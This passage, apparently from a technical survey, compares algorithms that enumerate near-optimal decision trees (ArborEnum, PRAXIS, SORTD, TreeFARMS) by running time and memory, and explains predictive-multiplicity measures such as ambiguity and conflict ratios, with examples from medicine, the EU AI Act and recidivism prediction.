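- A second version of LicketySNIP restricts its greedy steps to a small set of cuts from threshold guessing.
- The third proxy is LicketySPLIT itself, restricted entirely to that small set.

These restrictions apply only to the proxy, so the trees on the final list can still use any cut. But ArborEnum may discard a good split if the best subtree for one side needs a cut that the proxy cannot use.

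### Running time

The researchers used 20 data sets with between 108 and 253,680 cases. They set the depth limit to 5 and the tolerance to 0.03, and ran each method on three bootstrap samples with limits of 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory. The older programs received every cut as a separate yes/no feature. The table gives average times in seconds for λ = 0.02. The approximate version shown is the one with restricted greedy steps, and a dash means the program failed to finish on at least one sample.

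| Data set | Yes/no features | ArborEnum, exact | ArborEnum, approximate | PRAXIS | SORTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 120 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 240 |
| Diabetes | 185 | 1,373 | 4 | 64 | 232,016 |
| Bike | 279 | 1,380 | 8 | 117 | 86,351 |
| Diamonds | 2,074 | 16,616 | 39 | 77,628 | – |
| Wine | 2,640 | 81,043 | 11 | 7,189 | – |
| Adult | 27,237 | 141,689 | 292 | – | – |
| Helena | 1,540,012 | – | 186 | – | – |

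On the Bike data set, exact ArborEnum took 23 minutes and SORTD took 24 hours. Exact ArborEnum finished on 14 of the 20 data sets, SORTD on 6 and TreeFARMS on 2. Exact enumeration is still difficult when the leaf penalty λ is low, and the paper reports exact results on only 8 data sets for λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.005.

At λ = 0.02, the approximate version in the table was typically about 270 times as fast as the exact one where both finished. Limiting each measurement to 100 cuts also helps the older methods. PRAXIS finished on 11 of the 20 data sets with every cut and on all 20 with this limit.

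### Recall

At λ = 0.02, both LicketySNIP versions found every known tree on all the data sets where they finished. Across all three penalties, their lowest average recall was 0.945, on the Pol data set at λ = 0.005. The version whose proxy could use only coarse cuts fell to 0.667 on Coupon, which has 108 cases.

This version also had perfect recall on most data sets. For Coupon, the standard deviation of 0.577 means that it found every tree on two of the three samples and none on the third. With so few cases, a 3% tolerance permits trees at most one case worse than the best, so a small error in the proxy can exclude the whole set.

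The researchers measured recall against the method that found the most trees. So when the exact version did not finish, an approximate version with a recall of 1.000 could still have missed trees that all the others missed too.

As with PRAXIS, a larger budget can recover missing trees, but ArborEnum can extend its existing graph instead of starting again. On Pol, raising the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.0375 recovered all the trees that had been missing within the original threshold. The total time rose from 219 to 331 seconds, while the exact version took 98,967 seconds.

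### Adding cuts progressively

ArborEnum also has an anytime version, which still gives a usable list if the user stops it early. It can start with only the cuts its proxy selects for the continuous measurements. In each round, it adds a cut in every gap between neighboring available cuts and extends the graph. If there are no ties, each round roughly halves the largest distance from a possible cut to an available one, which in turn roughly halves the limit on the loss in the best objective.

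Working in rounds increased the running time by a median of 2.7% compared with using all the cuts from the start. Once every cut is available, the program can also strengthen its proxy until the list is exact. This step is much slower, and the researchers left it out of their tests.

### What coarse cuts hide

The anytime version can also show what a coarse list leaves out. Heile and colleagues tracked the results on eight data sets as the program added cuts, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 0.015. After each round, they counted the trees, the variables that appeared in at least one tree, and the cases that received conflicting predictions.

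All three counts were incomplete with coarse cuts. The program found most of the variables early, although it found new ones late in the run on some data sets. The number of cases with conflicting predictions took longer to settle, and the number of trees took longest.

This order makes sense because a variable counts as present once a single tree uses one of its cuts, and a rough cut is often enough for that. A conflict about a particular patient may require a cut on the other side of that patient's value. Coarse cuts are therefore safer for finding which variables can appear in good trees than for deciding which patients have an uncertain diagnosis. The experiment recorded only whether each variable appeared, so it does not show how quickly estimates of a variable's importance settle.

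### Choosing cut-offs for medical data

It helps to count the different values of each measurement before choosing a method. The diabetes data set has more than 250,000 cases, but all its possible cuts produce only 185 features, so there is little reason to use fewer. Laboratory values recorded to several decimal places can produce thousands of cuts, and the approximate version of ArborEnum is a sensible choice for them. If another program requires a coarse set of cuts, the user can repeat the analysis with more cuts and check whether new variables or conflicting diagnoses appear.

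The cuts supplied should include any cut-off that doctors already use. Quantiles and threshold guessing may both omit a body mass index of 30, for example, and then no tree on the list can use it. But if only established cut-offs are supplied, the list cannot show whether another value would work as well in these patients.

The exact position of a cut in a tree often has no medical meaning. If a tree splits at 29.6 and no training patient has a value between 29.6 and 30, moving the cut to 30 leaves every training prediction unchanged. If three training patients have values in between, the move adds at most three errors, and rescoring the tree shows whether it is still near-optimal. New patients with values between the two cuts may still receive different labels, so the revised tree needs testing on separate data.

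When good trees use many different cuts for the same measurement, the data do not determine a precise cut-off. In the blood-value example, five neighbouring cuts each gave trees in the set. Reporting that range would be more accurate than presenting the best cut as the point where the disease begins.

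## Comparing costs and choosing an algorithm

The time it takes to list the near-optimal trees depends on the number of features, the depth limit, the number of cases and the number of trees within the threshold. Some of these affect the time more than others, and their effects differ between programs.

### What makes a search expensive

The number of features and the depth limit matter most because they determine the maximum number of subproblems. With 20 yes/no features, raising the depth limit from 4 to 5 increases this maximum from 87,441 to 583,569. Keeping the limit at 4 but doubling the features to 40 increases it to 1,544,481.

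For their PRAXIS benchmark, Heile and colleagues prepared several data sets in two versions, one with more features than the other. On Churn, going from 81 features to 472 raised SORTD's time from 42 seconds to 34 hours, a factor of about 2,900. PRAXIS's time rose from 0.2 to 35 seconds, a factor of about 160. More features do not always widen the gap. On Covertype, going from 45 features to 96 multiplied SORTD's time by 21 and PRAXIS's by 27.

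Adding cases increases running time less than adding features does, because extra cases make each subproblem slower to process but create few new subproblems. PRAXIS took 40 minutes on Higgs, which has 11 million cases and 84 features, but more than four hours on Jannis, which has 57,580 cases and 247 features.

The number of trees affects memory more than time. With λ = 0.003, PRAXIS found about 10^11 trees for Christine in 14 minutes, using 98 gigabytes. For Bank, it found only 216,000 trees, using 3 gigabytes but taking 104 minutes. The 98 gigabytes for Christine come to about one byte per tree because the trees share most of their subtrees.

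### Worst-case time

TreeFARMS, SORTD and RESPLIT can take exponential time per tree because they may have to work through a huge number of subproblems that belong to no good tree, even if the set contains only one tree.

PRAXIS searches only subproblems that belong to at least one tree in the true set for its budget. This limits the total work:

1. The nodes at one level of a tree contain at most n cases between them, so for |R| trees the subproblems at that level contain at most |R| × n cases.
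2. For each subproblem, PRAXIS runs the proxy on all k features. The default proxy takes time of order k²d² per case, so one level takes time of order |R| × nk³d².
3. There are d levels, which gives the bound of |R| × nk³d³.

This bound still holds when PRAXIS repeats a search with a larger budget, because it does so only after finding a better subtree, which means there is at least one more tree to count.

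The time per tree is therefore polynomial, but |R| is the number of all trees within the budget, including those PRAXIS misses. If the budget comes from a poor proxy tree, |R| can be much larger than the size of the set the user wanted.

All of this is consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the best tree, because PRAXIS does not guarantee finding it and |R| can be exponentially large. NP-hardness does not prove that an exact method must take exponential time. The existing exact programs do take exponential time in the worst case, but a better algorithm might improve on that.

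### The benchmark

Heile and colleagues ran all four programs on one processor core, with limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes. The table shows some of their results for λ = 0.02, a tolerance of 0.03 and a depth limit of 5. Each entry gives the time in seconds and the peak memory in gigabytes, and a dash means the program did not finish.

| Data set | Cases | Features | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS | RESPLIT |
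|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 0.3 GB | 123,776 s, 22.0 GB | – | 2,564 s, 2.8 GB |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 0.1 GB | 7 s, 0.2 GB | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 12 s, 0.2 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 0.3 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 553 s, 28.3 GB | 49 s, 1.0 GB |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 1.2 s, 0.9 GB | 365 s, 3.3 GB | 12.5 s, 2.9 GB | 32 s, 2.0 GB |
| Magic | 19,020 | 80 | 31 s, 0.4 GB | 269 s, 0.9 GB | – | 596 s, 0.5 GB |
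| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 2,375 s, 21.5 GB | – | – | – |

PRAXIS is the fastest on all six data sets, but it is approximate. Its recall on Higgs is unknown because there is no exact list to compare with. The Higgs features are coarse, with only three quantile cuts for each measurement. Loading the data used nearly all of the 21.5 gigabytes.

SORTD is usually the faster of the two exact programs, but TreeFARMS was faster on Taxi and Diabetes, which both have many cases and few features. TreeFARMS was 29 times as fast on Taxi. It was only slightly faster on Diabetes, where it used 28 gigabytes of memory and SORTD used about one. Finding the best tree accounts for little of SORTD's time on Taxi. In a run with λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.02, SORTD took 1,987 seconds to enumerate the whole set, while STreeD found the best tree in 141 seconds.

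TreeFARMS loses this advantage when the leaf penalty is lower. With λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 0.01, it did not finish on Taxi, while SORTD took 1,673 seconds. On Diabetes it failed even at the higher penalty of λ = 0.01.

RESPLIT took more than twice as long as SORTD on Magic and was also slower on COMPAS. Since RESPLIT is approximate and SORTD is exact, SORTD is worth trying first on data sets of this size.

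PRAXIS can need far more memory than SORTD when its proxy does badly. The clearest case is Madelon, an artificial data set whose labels depend on how close each point is to certain corners of a hypercube. With 186 features, PRAXIS used 29 gigabytes and SORTD used 4.5. With λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.02, PRAXIS used 95 and SORTD used 4.8. The proxy's tree was much worse than the best one, so the budget was too high and PRAXIS kept many unnecessary subtrees. Heile and colleagues suggest using a stronger proxy, but in their tables it increased both time and memory for the 186-feature version at λ = 0.02.

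### How programs recognise a repeated subproblem

Much of the difference in memory use comes from how a program labels the subproblems it has solved so that it can look up their results later. There are three common choices for this label, or key.

TreeFARMS uses the first key, which lists the cases in the subproblem using one bit for each training case. This lets it recognise every repeated subproblem, but the key grows with the data set, to about 73 kilobytes for Covertype's 581,012 cases and 1.4 megabytes for Higgs.

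The second is the path of splits that leads to the subproblem. At depth 5 this takes at most 80 bits, however many cases there are. The program sorts the splits so their order does not matter, but it still solves a subproblem again when a different set of splits leads to the same cases.

PRAXIS uses the third key, a 64-bit fingerprint calculated from the list of cases. It is as short as a path and still allows PRAXIS to detect every repeat. Heile and colleagues compared the three keys within PRAXIS, with λ = 0.007 and a tolerance of 0.02.

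| Key | Churn, time | Churn, memory | Covertype, time | Covertype, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of cases | 658 s | 15.0 GB | 1,073 s | 75.4 GB |
| Path of splits | 4,640 s | 30.1 GB | 2,477 s | 1.4 GB |
| Fingerprint | 612 s | 1.3 GB | 1,021 s | 1.4 GB |

On Churn, which has 472 features, PRAXIS stored 211 million results with the short keys and 19 million with the long ones, because so many paths led to the same cases. The short keys therefore used more memory in total.

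Two different groups of cases can have the same fingerprint. For m stored groups, the probability of at least one such collision is about m²/2^65. Summed over all the tables PRAXIS keeps, this probability is about 1 in 154,500 for the Churn run and 1 in 3,583 for the Christine run, which had the most stored results. After a collision, PRAXIS might use the wrong proxy value and discard a good split. It would still return only trees within the budget, because it uses fingerprints only to store proxy values.

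The PRAXIS paper associates path keys with SORTD, but SORTD supports both paths and lists of cases as keys, and Arslan and colleagues used lists of cases in their experiments.

### Answering a question without listing the trees

Some questions about the Rashomon set can be answered without listing its trees. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) considers decisions such as how much food a restaurant should order for a given day. A regression tree puts that day in a leaf with similar past days, and the demand on those days gives the expected cost of any order. Different near-optimal trees select different past days. The user sets a target cost, and the method finds the order that meets it for the largest possible Rashomon set. The method therefore calculates the tolerance instead of requiring the user to set it.

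A tree affects the decision only through the training cases that share a leaf with the new case. Many trees put the new case in a leaf with the same group of training cases, so the program can work with groups instead of trees. For each group, it calculates the lowest objective of any tree that produces that group. It does this by fixing the new case's path and adding the best subtree to each branch that leaves the path.

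The same idea works for classification. In the two-test example, a new patient who is positive on both tests can share a leaf with only four groups of patients:

| Patients in the leaf | Number | Share who are ill | Lowest objective of such a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 50% | 51 |
| F positive | 50 | 82% | 20 |
| H positive | 50 | 82% | 20 |
| F and H positive | 40 | 90% | 21 |

A threshold of 22 excludes the first group, so all 18 trees in the set predict a risk of 82% or 90% for this patient. We know this without listing any of the trees.

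On real data there are too many groups to check all of them, so Bonasera and Pisinger start with the group from the best tree and find the decision that works for the largest tolerance. They then search for another group, within that tolerance, for which the decision misses the target. If there is one, they add it and choose a decision again. If there is none, this proves that the decision works for every tree within the tolerance. In their tests on artificial data, the median run needed only two such searches.

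Another test of the method used demand for chicken at a restaurant in Stuttgart. Compared with orders based on the best tree alone, the robust orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss on average, and their average cost in the worst 10% of cases was 8.3% lower. The difference in mean cost was not statistically significant.

A method that avoids the list must still find the best tree, which is difficult. The method solved every artificial problem at depth 2, but at depth 4 it solved only 0.4% of those with 100 cases and four continuous features. Nearly all the unsolved runs at depth 4 reached a limit of one million stored results while still looking for the best tree. That limit is low compared with the more than 100 million results PRAXIS stored for Christine, so a higher one would probably allow somewhat larger problems.

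This approach is enough for checking whether something holds for every good tree in one new case, such as whether they all give a patient the same diagnosis. It does not show how many trees give each diagnosis or produce trees for a doctor to compare. Questions about the whole data set, such as which tree is fairest, also need a different method.

### Which program to use

SORTD is the algorithm to try first if you need proof that the list is complete. It drops duplicate features, so afterwards you have to add the trees that use them. TreeFARMS is worth trying if you have fewer than about 50 features, hundreds of thousands of cases, a high leaf penalty and plenty of memory. PRAXIS can also produce a complete list if it uses an optimal proxy and lists of cases as keys, but it then loses its guarantee of polynomial time per tree.

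If you need only the best few thousand trees, SORTD is a good choice because you can stop it after that number. The top 100 trees are usually enough to find the leading variables, but Arslan and colleagues found that their full ranking of variables agreed well with the ranking from the top 10,000 on only 17 of 29 data sets. Even a short list can take a long time if the best tree is hard to find. On Churn with 472 features and λ = 0.01, STreeD took 13.5 hours to find the best tree. PRAXIS found a tree with the same objective in 149 seconds, so PRAXIS is more practical with this many features, even for a short list.

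PRAXIS is also the best choice for a full list when there are more than about 100 features. A second run with a larger budget can show whether the first missed any trees that matter.

For continuous measurements with many different values, use ArborEnum, usually in its approximate version.

TreeFARMS is a poor choice when memory is limited. SORTD is a safe choice for small data sets. PRAXIS can run without storing its proxy results. On the Bank data set, this reduced its memory use from 3 gigabytes to 0.3 but increased the time from under two hours to 20 hours. On Christine, it saved only about one of 98 gigabytes, because the trees themselves took up almost all the space. When that happens, the only effective remedy is to choose settings that admit fewer trees.

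## Measuring where the trees disagree about individual cases

Once a program has listed the near-optimal trees, we can run every patient through all of them and see who gets more than one diagnosis. Predictive multiplicity means that models with about equal scores make conflicting predictions for the same case. In the two-test example, the 18 trees compute four rules, which label the patients as follows:

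| Test results | Patients | F | H | F and H | F or H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | ill | ill | ill | ill |
| Only F positive | 10 | ill | healthy | healthy | ill |
| Only H positive | 10 | healthy | ill | healthy | ill |
| Neither positive | 40 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined two measures that later work has kept. Both compare the trees in the set with a reference tree t₀, usually the best one. Ambiguity is the share of cases that get a different label from at least one other tree in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that can change when one other tree replaces the reference. For n cases and a Rashomon set R,

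ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over t in R of 1[t(xᵢ) ≠ t₀(xᵢ)],

discrepancy = max over t in R of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[t(xᵢ) ≠ t₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels for case xᵢ differ and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity can draw on a different tree for each case, so it is never lower than discrepancy.

With "F" as the reference, the 20 patients with exactly one positive test can all get a different label, so ambiguity is 20%. Replacing "F" with "H" changes all 20 labels, so discrepancy is also 20%. Replacing "F" with either combined rule would change only 10.

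Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people, in which the label is positive when exactly one of two features is present, and each combination of features occurs 25 times. They use linear classifiers, which add up points for the features and compare the total with a cut-off. The four best classifiers each misclassify a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%, but everyone's predicted label depends on the choice of classifier, so ambiguity is 100%. Both measures also depend on the kind of model. A four-leaf tree makes no errors on this pattern, and the Rashomon set of trees for these data has an ambiguity of zero with λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.10.

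Accuracy limits discrepancy because, when two models give a person opposite labels, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of people they disagree about therefore cannot exceed their total errors. "F" and "H" make 18 errors each, so they can disagree about at most 36 people. They share 8 of those errors. Each shared error is counted twice in the 36, but the models agree on that person, so they disagree about 36 − 16 = 20 people.

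Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity without a list of models by searching, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite label. Across eight data sets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% when they allowed an error rate one percentage point above the lowest. For rearrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, the choice of classifier could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

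One pass through a complete list of trees is enough to compute both measures. If the list lacks some trees because the search was approximate or the cut points were coarse, the measures can miss conflicts.

### Conflicts between risk estimates

Comparing labels can exaggerate how much two trees disagree. If one tree puts a patient's risk at 49% and another at 51%, the labels differ although the estimates are almost the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) therefore counts a conflict only if the risk estimates differ by at least a chosen amount.

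A tree's risk estimate for a patient is the share of training cases in the patient's leaf that are ill. In the two-test example, the good trees estimate the risk at 82% or 90% for patients with two positive tests, and at 18% or 10% for patients with two negative tests. Ambiguity is 100% if a difference of 5 percentage points counts as a conflict, and 20% again if the threshold is 10 points.

Hsu and Calmon proposed a measure for a single case in *Rashomon Capacity*. Let p_t be the probabilities that tree t gives to the possible labels, and let w_t be a weight for each tree, with all weights adding up to 1. Then

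capacity = 2^C, with C = max over w of min over q of Σ_t w_t × KL(p_t ‖ q).

Here q is a compromise prediction, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k × log₂(p_k / q_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a tree's probabilities are from the compromise. The formula uses the best compromise for each set of weights, then takes the weights for which that compromise is worst. The result is 1 if all trees agree exactly, and it equals the number of labels if each label has some tree that is certain of it.

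For a patient with only test F positive, the most extreme estimates are 82% and 18%. The worst weights are one half each, the best compromise is 50%, and C is about 0.32, so the capacity is 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25. For a patient with two positive tests, the capacity is about 1.01. Hsu and Calmon warn that the capacity can look small even when the estimates differ a lot, and 1.25 seems low for a patient whose risk could be 18% or 82%. A doctor would probably learn more from the two percentages. The theory still helps to find them, because Hsu and Calmon proved that with two labels, at most two models determine the capacity of any case.

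### Duplicate trees and vote shares

Reporting the share of good trees that label a patient ill, for example 70%, gives more weight to rules that can be drawn as a tree in more ways within the threshold. In the two-test example, the Rashomon set contains "F" and "H" five times each and the combined rules four times each.

The excess votes cancel out in this symmetrical example. A patient with only F positive gets 9 votes for "ill" and 9 for "healthy", and the four rules are also evenly split. Small changes make the split uneven. Under the convention of Xin and colleagues, which labels every tied leaf "healthy", four trees remain and only one labels this patient ill. If a third test G always gives the same result as F and the tolerance is zero, the set consists of "F", "G" and "H", and two of the three trees label the patient ill. The vote for "ill" is therefore 50%, 25% or 67% for the same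 patient and evidence, while ambiguity is 20% in all three versions.

In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) measured how common duplicates are. They rewrote each tree as a list of conditions sufficient for a label, such as "F and H positive", and simplified the list as far as possible. Two trees have the same simplified form exactly when they give the same label for every combination of feature values. The table shows average results for trees from TreeFARMS with at most three questions on any path, λ = 0.01 and an additive tolerance of 0.02.

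| Data set | All trees | Without trivial splits | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On COMPAS, there were six trees for every rule, and removing splits whose two leaves have the same label still left almost twice as many trees as rules. Random sampling does not correct this, because Xin and colleagues' sampler gives every tree the same probability, so it draws rules with more trees more often.

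Keeping one tree per rule removes the duplicates, but the votes are still partly arbitrary. Five trees that split a blood value at neighbouring cut points are five different rules, even if they classify only a few patients differently. Together they get five votes, while a tree that uses another measurement gets one.

Duplicate trees don't affect ambiguity, discrepancy or Rashomon capacity, because these measures depend on the most extreme trees and not on how many there are. Omitting distinct trees can affect them, however. Most programs give each leaf its more common label, although a tree with the other label may still be within the threshold. Heile and colleagues found that allowing both labels enlarged the set by up to 40% with essentially no change in running time. A list restricted to the more common label may therefore underestimate ambiguity.

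Trees in a small set can disagree as much as those in a large one. With λ = 0.03, only "F" and "H" remain in the two-test example, but ambiguity is still 20%. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues found something similar with neural networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). Varying the random starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the order of the training data, but the networks with different starting weights disagreed more.

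### Individual performance under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to document their accuracy, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". High-risk uses include hiring, education and some medical devices. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that overall accuracy cannot meet this requirement. If equally accurate models disagree about a person, they say, those models cannot make a reliable prediction for that person. They propose reporting a conflict ratio for each person:

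conflict ratio = min(models that predict 1, models that predict 0) / number of models.

The ratio ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the two-test example, it is 0.5 for the 20 conflicted patients and 0 for everyone else. The δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level δ, and it equals ordinary ambiguity when δ = 0.

Most kinds of model have no equivalent of TreeFARMS, so a provider would have to retrain a model many times and keep the good versions. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared this method with TreeFARMS's complete lists of near-optimal trees on three data sets: COMPAS, student dropout, and income in the European Social Survey. They trained ordinary trees on small random samples of the data, varied the depth and other settings, and kept the trees whose objective was within 0.05 of the best. They ran TreeFARMS with the same tolerance and with λ between 0.01 and 0.015.

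On COMPAS, TreeFARMS found more than two million trees, which together had an ambiguity of 52.0%, compared with 48.0% for only 500 retrained trees. Retraining gave a lower ambiguity on all three data sets, as expected, since adding trees can add conflicts but can't remove them. At higher values of δ, retraining overestimated conflict on two data sets and tended to underestimate it on the third. The researchers point out that a complete list gives every tree equal weight, while retraining favours trees that ordinary software tends to produce. The duplicates in TreeFARMS lists are another reason not to treat its conflict ratios as the correct ones.

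Marx and colleagues had much less success with retraining. Their 1,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS gave an ambiguity of 10%, although the true figure for linear classifiers was 44%. They varied only the coefficient penalties, not the training data. Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the data too, and their other experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. On artificial data in which half the cases should have had a conflict ratio of 0.5, 200 trees trained on different random samples revealed far more of the conflict than 10,000 trees trained on the same sample.

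The 52% figure comes from a generous tolerance. On COMPAS, an additive tolerance of 0.05 is about 13% of the best objective and admits trees up to five percentage points less accurate than the best one. With about 5,500 training cases, the difference in accuracy between two trees that disagree on 20% of cases has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Some of the conflicts may therefore involve trees that are worse by more than sampling error would explain, and a person whose prediction changes only under such a tree has a weaker complaint.

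A complete list of the trees in the set can show that a person's prediction does not depend on which one the provider picks. If the trees were found by retraining instead, a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that retraining missed a tree that disagrees. The legal argument is less settled. Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply with the Act, and acknowledge that their advice to organisations using these systems goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

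### Why a vote share is not a probability

Nothing in the calculation of a conflict ratio makes it a measure of risk. A risk estimate is calibrated if, among people with an estimate of 80%, about 80% turn out to be ill. Vote shares need not be calibrated. For example, all 18 trees label the 40 patients with two positive tests as ill, yet 4 of them are healthy. The share also depends on the tolerance, the leaf penalty and the number of duplicates, which have nothing to do with the patient's health. One could conclude that a clinic should estimate the risk directly and ignore the disagreement.

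But calibrated models can disagree too, as Frohnapfel and colleagues and *Rashomon Capacity* note. The trees "F" and "H" are perfectly calibrated on the hundred patients. Of the patients to whom "F" gives a risk of 82%, 82% are ill, and the same is true of "H". For a patient with only F positive, one tree gives 82% and the other 18%, so the clinic cannot use calibration to choose between them. Here the clinic could look at the ten patients with the same results, five of whom are ill. With twenty features instead of two, there may be no patients with the same results.

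Unlike a risk estimate, ambiguity also shows whether a patient could have received a different diagnosis if the clinic had chosen another tree that fits the data about as well. One such tree that gives a different diagnosis is enough to show this, so no probabilities are necessary. This is a good reason to use ambiguity and discrepancy, but a weaker one to use the conflict ratio, because ranking patients by that ratio depends on the arbitrary weights.

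### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies disagreement among models that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Prisons in Catalonia estimate this risk with a tool called RisCanvi, and judges may consider the result in parole decisions. Singh and Castillo built new models from data on 17,542 releases. The models were scoring systems, not trees, and added up whole-number points. Singh and Castillo collected 78 models whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best model's and similar across groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

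Two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The researchers conclude that disagreement was limited, although the models' points for individual features varied widely. But about 30% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one model. Averaging over pairs makes the disagreement look small because a few models that differ from the rest hardly affect the average. The search that found the 78 models was also time-limited, so the full set could contain more conflicts.

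Singh and Castillo also proved how low the average agreement can be. For K models, let μ be K times their average error rate and f the fractional part of μ. Then

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

For the four rules in the two-test example, μ = 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 and the minimum agreement is 64%. The actual agreement is 87%, because all four rules are wrong about the same 8 patients. For the 18 trees it is higher, at 89%, because pairs of trees that compute the same rule always agree. On the Catalan data, agreement was also well above the minimum because the models made many of the same errors. Most disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

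### Handling a conflicted case

The simplest response to a conflict is to give no prediction. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that ambiguity is then the share of people who get no prediction. In the two-test example, the error rate falls from 18% for everyone to 10% for the 80 patients who still get a diagnosis. On COMPAS, however, about half the people would get no prediction. The figures for violent crime suggest that the burden could also fall more heavily on one group. A patient without a diagnosis may also go without treatment.

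Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend involving a person in highly conflicted cases. This helps if the person has information the trees don't use, such as the patient's symptoms. A doctor who has only the results of tests F and H can do no better than the trees, because half of the conflicted patients are ill whichever test is positive. People also have biases, and Singh and Castillo cite evidence that experts and laypeople overestimate the risk of reoffending.

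Having a person review only the conflicted cases also misses errors that every tree makes. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) distinguishes between audit cost, when a reviewer checks a correct prediction, and audit risk, when a wrong prediction gets no review. If a clinic uses "F" and reviews the 20 conflicted patients, 10 of the reviews check correct diagnoses, and 8 wrong diagnoses go unnoticed because every tree makes the same mistake.

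Banerjee and colleagues studied groups of neural networks, including fine-tuned language models, rather than trees. They flagged a case if the group's average prediction was close to the cut-off or if small changes to the input changed the predictions a lot. Compared with checking a single model, this greatly reduced audit risk and moderately increased the number of reviews. On some data sets, a fairly small group brought the risk close to zero. Flagging cases near the cut-off can also catch some errors that all the models share, which counting conflicts between models would miss.

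Ordering another test is a better option when the existing results are not enough to decide the diagnosis. If a further test gave the right answer for 90% of the 20 conflicted patients, errors among them would fall from 10 to 2, and total errors from 18 to 10. The drawbacks are cost, delay and any risk from the test, and the clinic needs evidence that the test works in these patients. Sometimes the missing result is one that a tree already uses. If F is positive and H is unknown, testing H settles the diagnosis for 40 of the 50 patients, because all four rules agree when both tests are positive. McTavish and colleagues developed a method for choosing the cheapest order of tests for a single tree, which reduced the average cost on all four of their data sets. The method does not choose tests to resolve conflicts between trees, but a clinic could adapt it to do so.

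Another proposal is to choose one of the good models at random for each case. If all lenders use the same model, they all refuse the same people, whereas random choice gives those people a chance with another lender. It doesn't improve accuracy, and the expected number of errors in the two-test example is still 18. A patient could also get a different diagnosis on a second visit, which would be hard to justify. Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike randomisation.

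Averaging many models usually gives more stable predictions, but the result is as hard to read as a random forest. The result also depends on how the votes split. The 18 trees are tied on all 20 conflicted patients, while the four trees from Xin and colleagues' convention vote three to one for "healthy". A majority vote among those four therefore gives the same predictions as "F and H", the rule that misses the most ill patients. Averaging the risk estimates of all 18 trees works better, since it gives each conflicted patient a risk of 50%, the share of these patients who are ill.

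One can also correct the models until they agree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein argued in 2023 that if two models give substantially different risks for the same group of people, at least one must be wrong about that group on average, and new data can show which. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) turned this into a practical method. It repeatedly finds the two models that disagree most, checks on separate data which is less accurate where they disagree, and moves that model's predictions towards the true labels and the average of all the models. This often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy remained competitive. The models came from several algorithms, not from a complete list of trees. For the patients with only F positive, enough new data would move both risk estimates, 82% and 18%, towards 50%. The models would then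 agree on the risk, but the clinic would still have to decide whom to treat.

Finally, an institution can resolve every conflict in the person's favour. Singh and Castillo gave each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, on the principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. The table compares this policy with single models of the same kind they trained without the fairness requirement.

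| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly labelled high-risk | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The percentages in the last two columns refer to people who did not reoffend and people who did, respectively. The policy spared many people a wrong high-risk label but missed almost twice as many reoffenders. It still missed far fewer than RisCanvi, which missed 84%. Part of the gain in accuracy may be specific to these data. The training cases for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had reoffended, so the models probably overestimated risk, and choosing the lowest score partly corrected this.

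In medicine, treating everyone whom at least one tree labels ill means using the rule "F or H", which makes sense only if missing an illness is worse than treating a healthy person. Such policies also depend on the tolerance. Adding a model to the set can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so a wider tolerance can make the policy more lenient even if nothing else changes.

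## Measuring which variables the good trees rely on

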